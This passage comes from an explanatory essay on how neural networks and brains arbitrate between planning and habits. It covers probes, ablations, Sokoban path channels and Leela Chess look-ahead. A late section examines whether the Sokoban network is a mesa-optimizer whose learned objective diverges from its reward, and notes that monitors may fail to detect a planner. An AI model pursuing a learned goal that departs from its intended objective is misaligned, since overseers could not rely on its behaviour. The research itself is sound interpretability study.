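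Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that the selection may be unstable, so that a probe trained on different answers from the same model might pick out different neurons. Their comparison of related models gives some idea of how much the selection can vary. The top 1 per cent of neurons in the original Qwen model and in the reward-trained version overlapped by about 44 per cent, and those in two reward-trained versions overlapped by about 38 per cent. Both figures are far above the 1 per cent or so expected by chance, though more than half of each set differs. The overlap also suggests that the original model already had many of these neurons before the reward training.

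The other confound is activation size, because a few numbers in the residual stream are often very large and zeroing them can disrupt a network whatever they represent. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues zeroed neurons selected by four methods for finding unusually large or influential parts of a network. This lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for zeroing the value neurons. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result in that layer, but they still list the overlap with large activations as an open problem. The biggest drop from zeroing value neurons came in layer 5, where they did not run these controls.

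*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes another problem with such experiments. Deleting the single direction that a probe reads does not remove the information, because a new probe can often recover it from the remaining activations. Zeroing a set of neurons is a different operation, but fitting a new probe afterward would still be a useful check. If that probe could still predict success, it would be hard to attribute the loss of accuracy to a loss of information about value.

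Arbitration also requires more information than a value neuron carries. If the planner has a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem and the heuristics have a 40 per cent chance, an arbiter has to compare the two, but a value neuron tracks a single estimate for the whole model. A low estimate might still cause a network to abandon a heuristic and start planning. Researchers could test this by slightly lowering the value neurons' activity, rather than zeroing it, and checking whether the model changes its method. So far, there is evidence that these neurons track expected success, but none that they determine which strategy controls the network.

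### Gain and learning in a network with fixed weights

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found something closer to a gain signal in Llama-3.1-70B. The model's activations encode both how surprising the latest token was and the entropy of its next prediction, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern for high surprise, entropy rose, and when they pushed towards low surprise, it fell. Pushing along the pattern for entropy itself had almost no effect, so that pattern seems mainly to reflect the entropy rather than control it.

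Asvin G. and Lindsey also measured the effect of surprise by adding tokens of their choice to a text. The change in entropy approximately followed

(H′ − H)/H = a(S − H)/H + β

where H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, S the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of 0.1 for a and 0 for β, a token twice as surprising as expected raises entropy by 10 per cent. In ordinary text, β was close to zero. In the chat format, it was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when a token was no more surprising than expected.

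This resembles the role proposed for noradrenaline, since an unexpected event changes how the whole system responds. End-to-end training can thus produce a signal with broad effects. But lowering a shared gain also spreads probability more widely, and it does not change which strategy prevails. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how surprise affects entropy. An experiment on arbitration would have to raise the surprise signal while measuring the planner's and the heuristics' contributions separately, to see whether one shrinks more than the other.

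Networks have teaching signals during training. When a language model learns to predict text, gradient descent adjusts the score of the token that occurred in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it. This is the same calculation as an action prediction error, except that the "action" is usually the next word in text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning later adds a reward for good answers. Neither signal reaches a deployed model whose weights are fixed, whereas a brain keeps receiving reward, as Byrnes emphasises.

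A prediction error can still affect what a model does later in the same prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B learn a simplified two-step task by trial and error over 30 rounds. They used a second network to break the model's activations into separate features, and found one that rose and fell with reward prediction errors (a correlation of 0.58). Setting that feature to zero made the model perform significantly worse. They did not compare whether planning or habit better explained the model's choices, so the result is evidence of learning from errors but not of arbitration.

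This learning exists only in the activations, which the model computes from the text in its prompt. If a deployed model's planner pursues the wrong thing, feedback in the prompt may correct it for the rest of that task. The next task starts from the same weights, so the planner can make the same mistake again.

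## A recurrent network that learned to switch strategies without a separate arbiter

A small recurrent network trained in 2024 seems to switch between planning and habit without a dedicated arbiter, although the frontal reliability signals seen in people may belong to one. The network builds on earlier work in which networks learned new tasks through their activity while their weights stayed fixed.

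### Learning with frozen weights

A recurrent network feeds its activity at each step back in as input at the next, so it can carry information forward. This is enough for a simple kind of learning. Suppose the activity V of one unit represents the value of an action, and fixed connections update it after each reward r:

new V = 0.8 × V + 0.2 × r

If V starts at 0.5, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.6 and a second raises it to 0.68. A missing reward then lowers it to 0.54. This is the habit system's usual update, but the weights on the old V (0.8) and the reward (0.2) never change.

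Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained networks that learn this way. Most had 48 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, each with built-in gates that control what it stores, keeps and passes on. At every step the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward, and produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The networks were trained with actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated.

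The researchers trained the network on thousands of episodes with varying odds of reward, then froze its weights. Given two options with unknown odds, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one. In another task, it adjusted faster when the odds changed often, as people do. The learning rates implied by its choices were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

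On the two-step task, the frozen 2018 network showed the pattern expected of a planner. Unlike most people, it showed no sign of habit, and its reward prediction errors closely matched a planner's. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported the same planning pattern, and found that performance fell to chance when the network did not receive its rewards as input.

Wang and colleagues propose that the brain learns to plan in a similar way. Over many tasks, dopamine prediction errors slowly adjust connections in the prefrontal cortex and the structures linked to it, until activity there becomes a second, faster learning system. Planning could then emerge from model-free training. The theory predicts that disrupting dopamine signals during initial training would interfere with learning to plan, and that disabling the prefrontal cortex would remove the influence of planning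 on dopamine signals.

A mouse experiment supports the idea that fast learning happens in neural activity. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, used light to activate or inhibit dopamine neurons as trained mice found out the outcome of each trial in a two-step task. Neither manipulation changed the next choice, although real rewards had a strong effect. Activating the same neurons just after the first choice made mice more likely to repeat it, so the stimulation worked.

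The result fits less well with another part of the 2018 proposal. Wang and colleagues suggested that dopamine might also carry information about rewards into the prefrontal network, and when they simulated this version, altering the dopamine signal changed later choices. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues instead model the cortex as a recurrent network that learns by predicting its next observation, while a separate network representing the basal ganglia learns from reward.

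### Attractors in place of an arbiter

The 2018 network could gain little by switching strategies, because using the task's structure always helped. *Network computational mechanism underlying uncertainty-driven arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (Wang and Averbeck, 2024), by a different team, changed the task so that planning was sometimes the worse choice.

On each trial the network chooses action A1 or A2 and reaches state S1 or S2. One state is rewarded more often than the other, for example 80 per cent of the time against 20, and these probabilities swap about every 50 trials. In world W1, A1 usually leads to S1 and A2 to S2. In world W2 the pairings are reversed. The network has to infer which world it is in, and it observes the wrong state with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The world, the error rate and the reliability of the transitions stay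 fixed for a block of 300 trials.

How much a planner learns from a reward depends on how often its observations are wrong. If the usual transition happens 80 per cent of the time, the better action earns a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the worse one with probability 0.32. For a habit system, a reward after A1 is about 2.1 times as likely if A1 is the better action. A planner with accurate observations learns more, because a reward in S1 is 4 times as likely if S1 is the richer state. If a quarter of its observations are wrong and the planner treats them all as correct, this ratio falls to about 1.9 (assuming it tries both actions equally often). If half are wrong, the ratio is 1 and the planner learns nothing.

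Wang and Averbeck used a single network of 128 LSTM units, all connected to one another. They trained it with an actor-critic method, first on accurate observations and then with observation error rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. They tested it at these rates and at 0.05 and 0.1. They classified its behaviour by fitting a planning model and a habit model to its choices. The network behaved like a planner when observations were reliable and like a habit system when they were not, although its design contained no planner, habit system or arbiter.

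The researchers then looked for the direction in the network's activity that best indicated which world it was in. When the network behaved like a planner, activity moved to one side in W1 and to the other in W2. When it behaved like a habit system, activity stayed near the centre in both worlds.

They also measured how activity tended to move from each position along this direction, and used this to build an energy landscape in which activity runs downhill. A valley is an attractor, where activity tends to settle. The landscape had two deep valleys, one for each world, when observations were reliable, but activity stayed in the centre when they were unreliable.

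A simple formula, not taken from the study, shows how one landscape can turn into the other. Let x be the position along the direction and suppose it changes at the rate

a × x − x³

If a is 1, activity at 0.5 moves away from 0 at a rate of 0.375 and settles at 1, while activity at −0.5 settles at −1. If a is −1, activity at 0.5 moves back towards 0 at a rate of 0.625. Reliable observations would act like a positive a and unreliable ones like a negative a.

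On this account, arbitration is a property of dynamics that the whole network shares, so there is no separate arbiter to remove. An observer could still follow the handover between strategies by tracking the position of the network's activity. But blocking the handover could be difficult, because the same activity encodes which actions lead where. Holding it at the centre would also remove the model that a planner needs.

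The switch may come from summed control rather than gating. At the centre, the network predicts that each action is equally likely to lead to either state, so planning would favour neither action and even a weak habit would determine the choice. The same explanation may apply to the human experiment with equally likely outcomes. Researchers could test it by measuring whether habit's contribution shrinks or stays the same when the network plans.

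### Limits of the evidence

The two-page conference paper reports no ablation of the direction that represents the world, so it is unclear whether the network uses that information. A fully connected network might also develop specialised units during training, so the network may have learned an arbiter even though none was built in.

Part of the result was also unavoidable, because at an error rate of 0.5 the observations contain no information about which world the network is in. Its activity could not separate the two worlds whatever its mechanism. Intermediate error rates are more informative. If the usual transition happens 80 per cent of the time and a quarter of observations are wrong, A1 appears to lead to S1 on 65 per cent of trials in W1 and 35 per cent in W2. An ideal observer would need about 25 trials to be 99 per cent sure of the world, compared with about six if observations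 were accurate, but would still know the world for most of the block. If the network's activity stayed near the centre throughout such a block, a lack of information would not explain it, and arbitration would be a more plausible explanation.

The labels "planning" and "habit" come from the models the researchers fitted, and the network's real strategy may match neither. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* fits very small networks, often with one to four units, to the choices of people and animals, without choosing labels in advance. These networks predicted individual behaviour better than the classical models, and their dynamics revealed strategies those models had missed, such as learning rates that depend on the network's current state.

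An intervention would provide better evidence than the decoder. Researchers could push activity towards the centre during a block with reliable observations and check whether choices become more habitual. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* describes how to test such mechanisms in recurrent networks by altering activity and connections. In a similar test in 2018, Wang and colleagues reduced the activity of the two units that best tracked how often the odds changed, and the network adapted more slowly.

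Networks with separate parts are easier to test. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a design with a separable recurrent network, and ablating that network moves behaviour on the two-step task away from the planning pattern. Planning-like behaviour can therefore depend on a removable part when the designers supply one, but the result doesn't show that end-to-end training would produce such a part by itself.

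### Planning or a lookup table

Behaviour on the two-step task is also an unreliable sign of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated two strategies that look like planning but never predict the consequences of an action.

One strategy follows fixed rules such as "after a reward in S1, choose A1". It is fairly easy to detect because only the last trial affects the next choice. The other, called a latent-state strategy, uses the recent history of rewards to infer which state is currently richer, and has a fixed response to each inference. In the simulations, it earned about as much as planning and produced very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish it from planning by comparing how well each model fitted the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each strategy and knew the exact form of both.

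The 2018 network may have used a latent-state strategy. Wang and colleagues ruled out the fixed rules but acknowledged that the two-step task could not rule out this alternative. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on a similar task. A latent-state model, unlike a planning model, matched the networks' trial-by-trial choice probabilities. The match improved with more training, which fits the prediction that long training favours heuristics but doesn't show that the networks planned at first.

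The 2024 task is harder to solve this way, because the right response to a reward in S1 depends on the world. But a network could infer both the world and the richer state, then look up the right response.

| World | Richer state | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | S1 | A1 |
| W1 | S2 | A2 |
| W2 | S1 | A2 |
| W2 | S2 | A1 |

A network that used this table would also need to represent the world, and could do so with the same two attractors. The attractors therefore suggest that the network uses the task's structure, but not that it predicts consequences. If it relies on the table, it is still arbitrating without a separate arbiter, but between two heuristics rather than between a heuristic and a planner.

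Akam and colleagues suggest three remedies: less training, recordings of neural activity, and a task in which the usual transitions sometimes reverse. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such reversals to prevent fixed responses to the location of reward. Reversals complicate the lookup strategy, but a network with enough training could still learn a larger lookup table. Reducing training is also less practical for a network that needs thousands of episodes to learn the task.

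Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could not distinguish planning from hidden-state inference using choices alone, even with 181,323 trials from 18 mice, but dopamine recordings helped. A reward in one state reduced the dopamine response to the other state on the next trial, as expected if the mice inferred a single hidden fact about which state was richer. A standard planner that learns each state's value separately would not show this effect. Their network model reproduced the effect without planning. Its cortical part predicted the next observation only after the model had chosen an action, and used the prediction only to adjust weights during training. So finding a predictive model inside a network does not show that the network plans.

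A better test is to give the network goals it has never seen. Wang and colleagues did this with a map of 32 states in which the effects of actions stayed the same but the rewards moved in every episode. The network received the new rewards as input and had five steps to process them before taking five actions. The rewards could be arranged in more than a billion ways, far more than the number of training episodes. With its weights frozen, the network performed almost optimally on new arrangements and did better than a program that took the shortest path to the largest reward.

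Memorised answers cannot explain this result, so it is much stronger evidence that model-free training can produce a planner than results from the two-step task are. But the test did not require arbitration. Adding unreliable observations would let researchers check whether a network that really plans also learns when to rely on habit.

### Recurrent and feedforward decisions

Activity needs time to settle into an attractor, and a transformer has no recurrent loop within a single forward pass. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a preprint from October 2026, describes activity during decisions as mostly self-generated in the brain and mostly driven by input in five language models. This comparison is unreliable because the analysis originally described the input with two numbers for the brain but eight for the models. When the preprint re-examined two models using two numbers, the result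 reversed.

In a control experiment, *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* trained three types of recurrent network and three types of feedforward network, including a transformer, to make the same decision with about the same accuracy, then measured how much of their activity persisted from one step to the next. If 90 per cent persists at each step, 35 per cent of a disturbance remains after ten steps. If 93 per cent persists, 48 per cent of the disturbance remains.

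Persistence increased more at the moment of decision in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones. The difference was clearest when a network had to hold its choice through a delay with no new input. In that case, all three recurrent types ranked above all three feedforward types. When input continued until the end, only one recurrent type ranked above the best feedforward type.

Two networks can therefore reach the same decisions through different dynamics, and the 2024 mechanism may not carry over to transformers. A transformer could represent which strategy suits the situation by attending to earlier tokens, without maintaining the answer through recurrent activity. It might still switch strategies without a separate arbiter, but a search for valleys like those in the recurrent network could miss how it does so.

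### What training has to contain

Training does not reward a network for learning arbitration if one strategy always works best. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows that planning does not improve performance on the original two-step task. In simulations of that task by Akam and colleagues, planning and habit each earned a reward on about 56 per cent of trials. On a version with more predictable outcomes, planning earned a reward on 65 per cent of trials and habit on 59. A network therefore gains little by planning on the original task or by using habit on the more predictable version. Wang and Averbeck avoided both problems by varying the error rate. The network also needed enough trials in each block to detect which condition it was in.

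Practice at changing strategy may matter too. In the 2024 task, the error rate stayed constant within each block, while conditions in the human experiment changed every few trials. The network might therefore pick a strategy early in a block and be slow to change it if observations suddenly became unreliable.

Ritz, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control*, tested the effect of such practice on networks that had to compare different pairs of inputs depending on a cue. Some networks trained only on single trials. Others did two trials in a row during the last tenth of training, and the cue sometimes changed between them. Both groups did about equally well on the first trial of a new sequence, but the networks that had practiced consecutive trials did much better on the second, mainly when the task changed.

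The practised networks had learned to return between trials to a neutral state, roughly midway between the states for the two tasks. EEG recordings from 56 people showed a similar pattern. Networks without practice moved directly from one task's state towards the other's. Ritz and colleagues also removed the networks' built-in gates and found that one kind, the update gate, was necessary and sufficient for learning the two-trial sequences. So networks that appear to have no arbiter may still depend on gates inside their individual units.

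These tasks included a cue and did not test planning against habit, but they show that a network can learn two skills without learning to switch between them well. Similarly, a network could learn both a planner and a set of heuristics but switch between them badly, unless its training rewarded switching.

The kind of training also affects the mechanism. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Maslennikov (2025) trained recurrent networks on the same decision tasks and found that reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which trains on correct answers, produced different attractor structures. The valleys in the 2024 network may therefore depend on training by reward, and a network trained to imitate correct choices on the same task might switch strategies differently.

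## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Sokoban gives better evidence of learned planning than the two-step task, because every level is a new puzzle and researchers have worked out much of how one network solves the levels. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares.

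### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network. It has three recurrent layers and runs through all three three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates each number using the values at that square and its neighbours, weighted by small tables called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. Activity carries over from one move to the next.

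Earlier designs included parts that imitate tree search or simulate the future. Guez and colleagues left these out and used the same kind of model-free training as for the recurrent networks described earlier, so their network was never trained to predict what a push would do. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels, compared with 84 per cent for a network built to simulate future moves.

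Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. Their network handled new levels, learned from fairly few examples and did better with extra time to compute. When they held it still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. But Shah's objection to inferring search from clever behaviour applies here too, so the case that the network plans depends on evidence from inside it.

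### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a network of this design. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. They don't require it to have a separate model of the world.

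The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next arrive at the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet did far better than probes that read the board directly. The predictions for all the squares, drawn together, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

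The network also revised these routes before acting on them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the target that looked nearest. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it further. Within a few passes through its layers, the network had switched to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. Examples like this one come from levels they designed by hand, but they also measured plans in 1,000 episodes and found that the plans matched the agent's later moves increasingly well over 15 extra passes.

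To test whether the plan controls behaviour, the researchers edited it. Each answer the probe can give, such as "right" or "never", has its own direction in the activations, so adding that direction to a square's activations writes the answer into the plan. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They marked the short route "never" and wrote in the first step of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels the network solved by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

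| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot from edit to edit. Simple disruption may therefore explain some of the effect on boxes in the first layer, but it can't explain the results in the third.

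Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" marks at every step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that when they stopped editing a bad plan into the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. A planner that recovers like this influences the outcome more than its control of any single move suggests. A brief intervention may therefore change a move without changing the outcome.

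### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism. They found that individual channels, which they call path channels, store the intended moves, so the plan can be read without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, 21 have no clear meaning and the rest mark things like the targets and the very next move.

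The network builds a path in four steps, which overlap in time.

1. *Start.* Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. *Extend.* Other kernels carry this activity one square further at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.
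3. *Prune.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and weaken it, which lets another branch grow.
4. *Select.* Where two directions compete for the same square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger remains.

The extension kernels encode where a push in each direction would move a box, so they contain part of a model of the game. The network learned this part without being given it or being scored on predicting the board.

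Pruning is the step most like a search. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and ran into a wall. The negative value from the wall travelled back to the junction, and the path grew along a different branch until it met the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went straight through the wall. They then made the same edit in 512 levels, at moments when a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 49 per cent in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other causes.

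A made-up rule shows how mutual inhibition settles a close contest. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and at every pass

new value = 1.4 × own value − 0.4 × rival's value

The gap between the "down" and "right" values grows by a factor of 1.8 with each pass. After five passes, "down" is 0.88 and "right" is 0.12, and after six, "right" is below zero. In the real network, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

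This competition affects only the channels for roughly the next ten moves. Separate channels hold moves up to about 50 steps away, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square now and another downward across it later. Once the first push is over, the inhibition ends and the later move passes into the short-term channels.

### Selecting a path is not arbitration

This inhibition selects one option and suppresses the rest, as an arbiter might, but the options are directions rather than strategies. A "down" signal has the same effect whether it comes from a complete path to a target or from a rule of thumb. Nothing in the known mechanism estimates how reliable the planner has been or scales its contribution as a whole. The mechanism is closer to summed control, with the selection made afterward, as when the basal ganglia compare the total support for two movements.

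Heuristics influence which plan the network forms. They include the preference for straight lines, a slight bias in the inhibition that favours "down" over "right" when two routes are equally good, and a resistance to edits that would push a box into an obvious trap. These heuristics act within the path channels, and the agent's next move then comes from those channels. One set of channels picks out the planned move at the agent's current square, another spreads it across the whole board, and the output layers read it from the second set. In the part of the network that researchers understand, no separate habit system competes with the planner for that output.

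### How separable the planner is

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their classification with an ablation that set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from a single observation and the untouched channels. The channel could still take part in current calculations but could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate (per cent) |
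|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so stored plans are concentrated in channels that researchers can identify and remove.

That is only half of the double dissociation found in rats, because both ablations lowered the same score. The 10.5 per cent drop might reflect lost heuristics, which Taufeeque and colleagues think some of the other channels support, or damage to the parts that turn a plan into a move. Erasing the path channels may not have abolished planning either. The network runs nine layers of computation before every move and could rebuild part of its plan each time, so it may not have relied on heuristics for the levels it still solved.

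The ablation used medium-difficulty levels, which Guez and colleagues had created by keeping only puzzles that a smaller network without memory failed to solve in ten attempts. That network solved about 95 per cent of the ordinary levels, so erasing memory would probably have a smaller effect on those. A better test of separability would use one set of levels that a greedy strategy can solve and another that it can't, and look for one ablation that harms performance only on the first set and another that harms performance only on the second.

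Editing the channels gives more direct evidence of control. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different move at 10,000 moments of play. They succeeded in 88.1 per cent of trials by editing the box- and agent-movement channels together, 86.3 per cent with box channels alone and 53.2 per cent with agent channels alone. The last figure is lower partly because agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. For edits based on the 2024 probes, the box and agent figures were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The measure is generous because a trial counts as a success if the agent can be made to take any of the alternative moves. It also covers only one move at a time, whereas Bush and colleagues changed whole routes.

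### Pausing to plan

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points of reward with every move. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five moves of a level. They argue that the network has learned to pace so that it has more time to plan, and three results support this.

- When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared.
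- Plans were worse when a cycle began than at comparable moments without one, scoring 51 against 68 on a scale where 100 means that the probe predicted every later push correctly. During cycles they improved about 60 per cent faster.
- The researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent in cycles stayed roughly the same.

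The reward scheme explains why pausing can help. Finishing a level earns 10 points plus 1 for the last box, and it ends the move penalties, which total about 3 points for a typical 30-move solution and 12 points for a failed attempt that runs to the 120-move limit. Finishing is therefore worth roughly 20 points more than failing. Six wasted moves lose 0.6 points, so they increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of finishing by more than 3 percentage points. In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent on average, and by more on levels with long solutions. Pausing on the easiest levels would reduce the reward, so training should favour a network that pauses mainly when its plan is poor.

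The pause looks like a learned allocation of planning time, similar to that in the cost-benefit account of how people decide whether planning is worth the effort, but it may not involve an arbiter. If the agent starts pushing only once a path connects a box to a target, an incomplete plan would delay it without any part of the network weighing the benefits of planning against the effort. The known mechanism does not include a trigger for the pause.

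The allocation is also imperfect. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, without it the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and could no longer solve the level. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by the same research group, concludes that the network is greedy by default. A commenter on the post asked whether the extra time goes into search or just lets the network extract more complex features, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The later work on path channels largely answers this by showing that paths grow and dead ends disappear from one pass to the next. A deeper network could in principle do the same, so the two descriptions need not conflict.

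Planning appeared early in training. The mutual inhibition between directions was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and most of the benefit from extra thinking time had emerged by 70 million. After about 200 million steps, this benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network developed better heuristics for when to think. A network that has learned to pause on its own would gain less from a pause that researchers impose, so the decline need not reflect a shift from planning to habit like the one seen in overtrained rats.

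### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 results establish that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must have both a search process and an internal objective.

The evidence for search is fairly strong, although in 2024 the researchers reported, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and compare their values. They had found no value attached to each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with how much work a standard search algorithm needed on the same level. The 2025 study found competing paths, backtracking and selection. The network mostly compares pieces of paths, square by square, rather than complete plans, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require any particular search algorithm.

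The network's objective is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the path channels' activations also work as values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the path with the highest value. These values leave out the penalty of 0.1 for each move. To show this, the researchers gave the network a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote both routes into its starting activations with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and selected the longer one, which incurs at least 0.6 more in penalties. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network selected the shorter one. It favours the path that connects first and most strongly.

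This difference is harmless in ordinary play because paths grow about one square at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and the agent behaves as if it counted moves. The mismatch is the same kind as in the maze with red doors. But the researchers produced a bad choice only by writing half-finished plans into the network, so this is weak evidence about how a learned goal might go wrong in use.

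It is also debatable whether the network represents an objective at all. A high activation means both that the agent intends a move and that the move is good, and the preference for short paths exists only in how fast paths grow. The researchers' slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe what they found as "sort of a value function". The network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer on a loose reading of the definition, but on a strict reading it has only a learned search, without a separately stored goal.

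Either way, the label adds little to the steering argument, which concerns a planner among heuristics, because most channels in this network are mainly for planning. The planner also has a narrow range of goals. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about the maze network that led to this research, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" but of little use for studying more capable ones, because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network is more complex, but all its known plans are still for getting boxes onto targets.

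### What may not carry over to other networks

The network has 1.29 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Its plans are also unusually easy to find, because every channel is a map of the board and a plan appears as a line on that map. A language model has no such board. The network is also recurrent, so it can reuse the same extension kernels at every pass. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a transformer would need a new copy of a search step in each layer, and a result from a recurrent network does not challenge that argument. However, Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence may not be essential.

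The mechanism seems stable within this design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and mutual inhibition in most.

The network often failed on boards much larger than those in training because its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. As an illustration, if a path keeps 80 per cent of its strength with each new square, only 3.5 per cent remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the 80 per cent to 96, leaving 54 per cent after 15 squares. In the real network, multiplying the kernels by 1.2 made it possible to solve some levels as large as 40 × 40, though larger multipliers could trap the network in bad plans. A planner that learned in one range of situations may therefore be least dependable in unfamiliar ones, where, according to the steering argument,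 it should take over.

Finding a planner also depends on knowing what to look for. Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) gave groups of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the earlier results. The groups recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of Bush and colleagues' findings. They were good at probing but struggled to change the network's behaviour by altering its plans, and they missed that it plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. Someone monitoring a network for a planner could make the same mistake, and would have fewer clues about what to probe for if the network's task were not laid out on a grid.

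The training task is the most serious limit on what the network can show about arbitration. Sokoban rewarded planning throughout training, and the only reason to plan less was that planning took time. The network never faced anything like the unreliable observations that made planning the worse strategy for the 2024 recurrent network, so training put little pressure on it to develop an arbiter between planning and heuristics. Its planner rarely has to overcome a strong conflicting heuristic, whereas in a chess network such heuristics can override a correct look-ahead.

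## A chess network whose look-ahead is overruled

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network learned from games the engine played against itself. In normal play, the network guides a search program that engineers wrote. Researchers who study learned planning turn that program off and examine the network alone. The network processes a position in one pass through 15 transformer layers and gives every legal move a probability.

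Looking ahead would help the network with its training task, which was to predict how a search guided by an earlier network would allocate its computation among the possible moves. The network has to reproduce the results of that search in a single pass, a clear case of what Millidge calls amortized optimization. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and a move's score depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

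### Look-ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning line of play. The researchers count both players' moves, so the "third move" is the solver's second.

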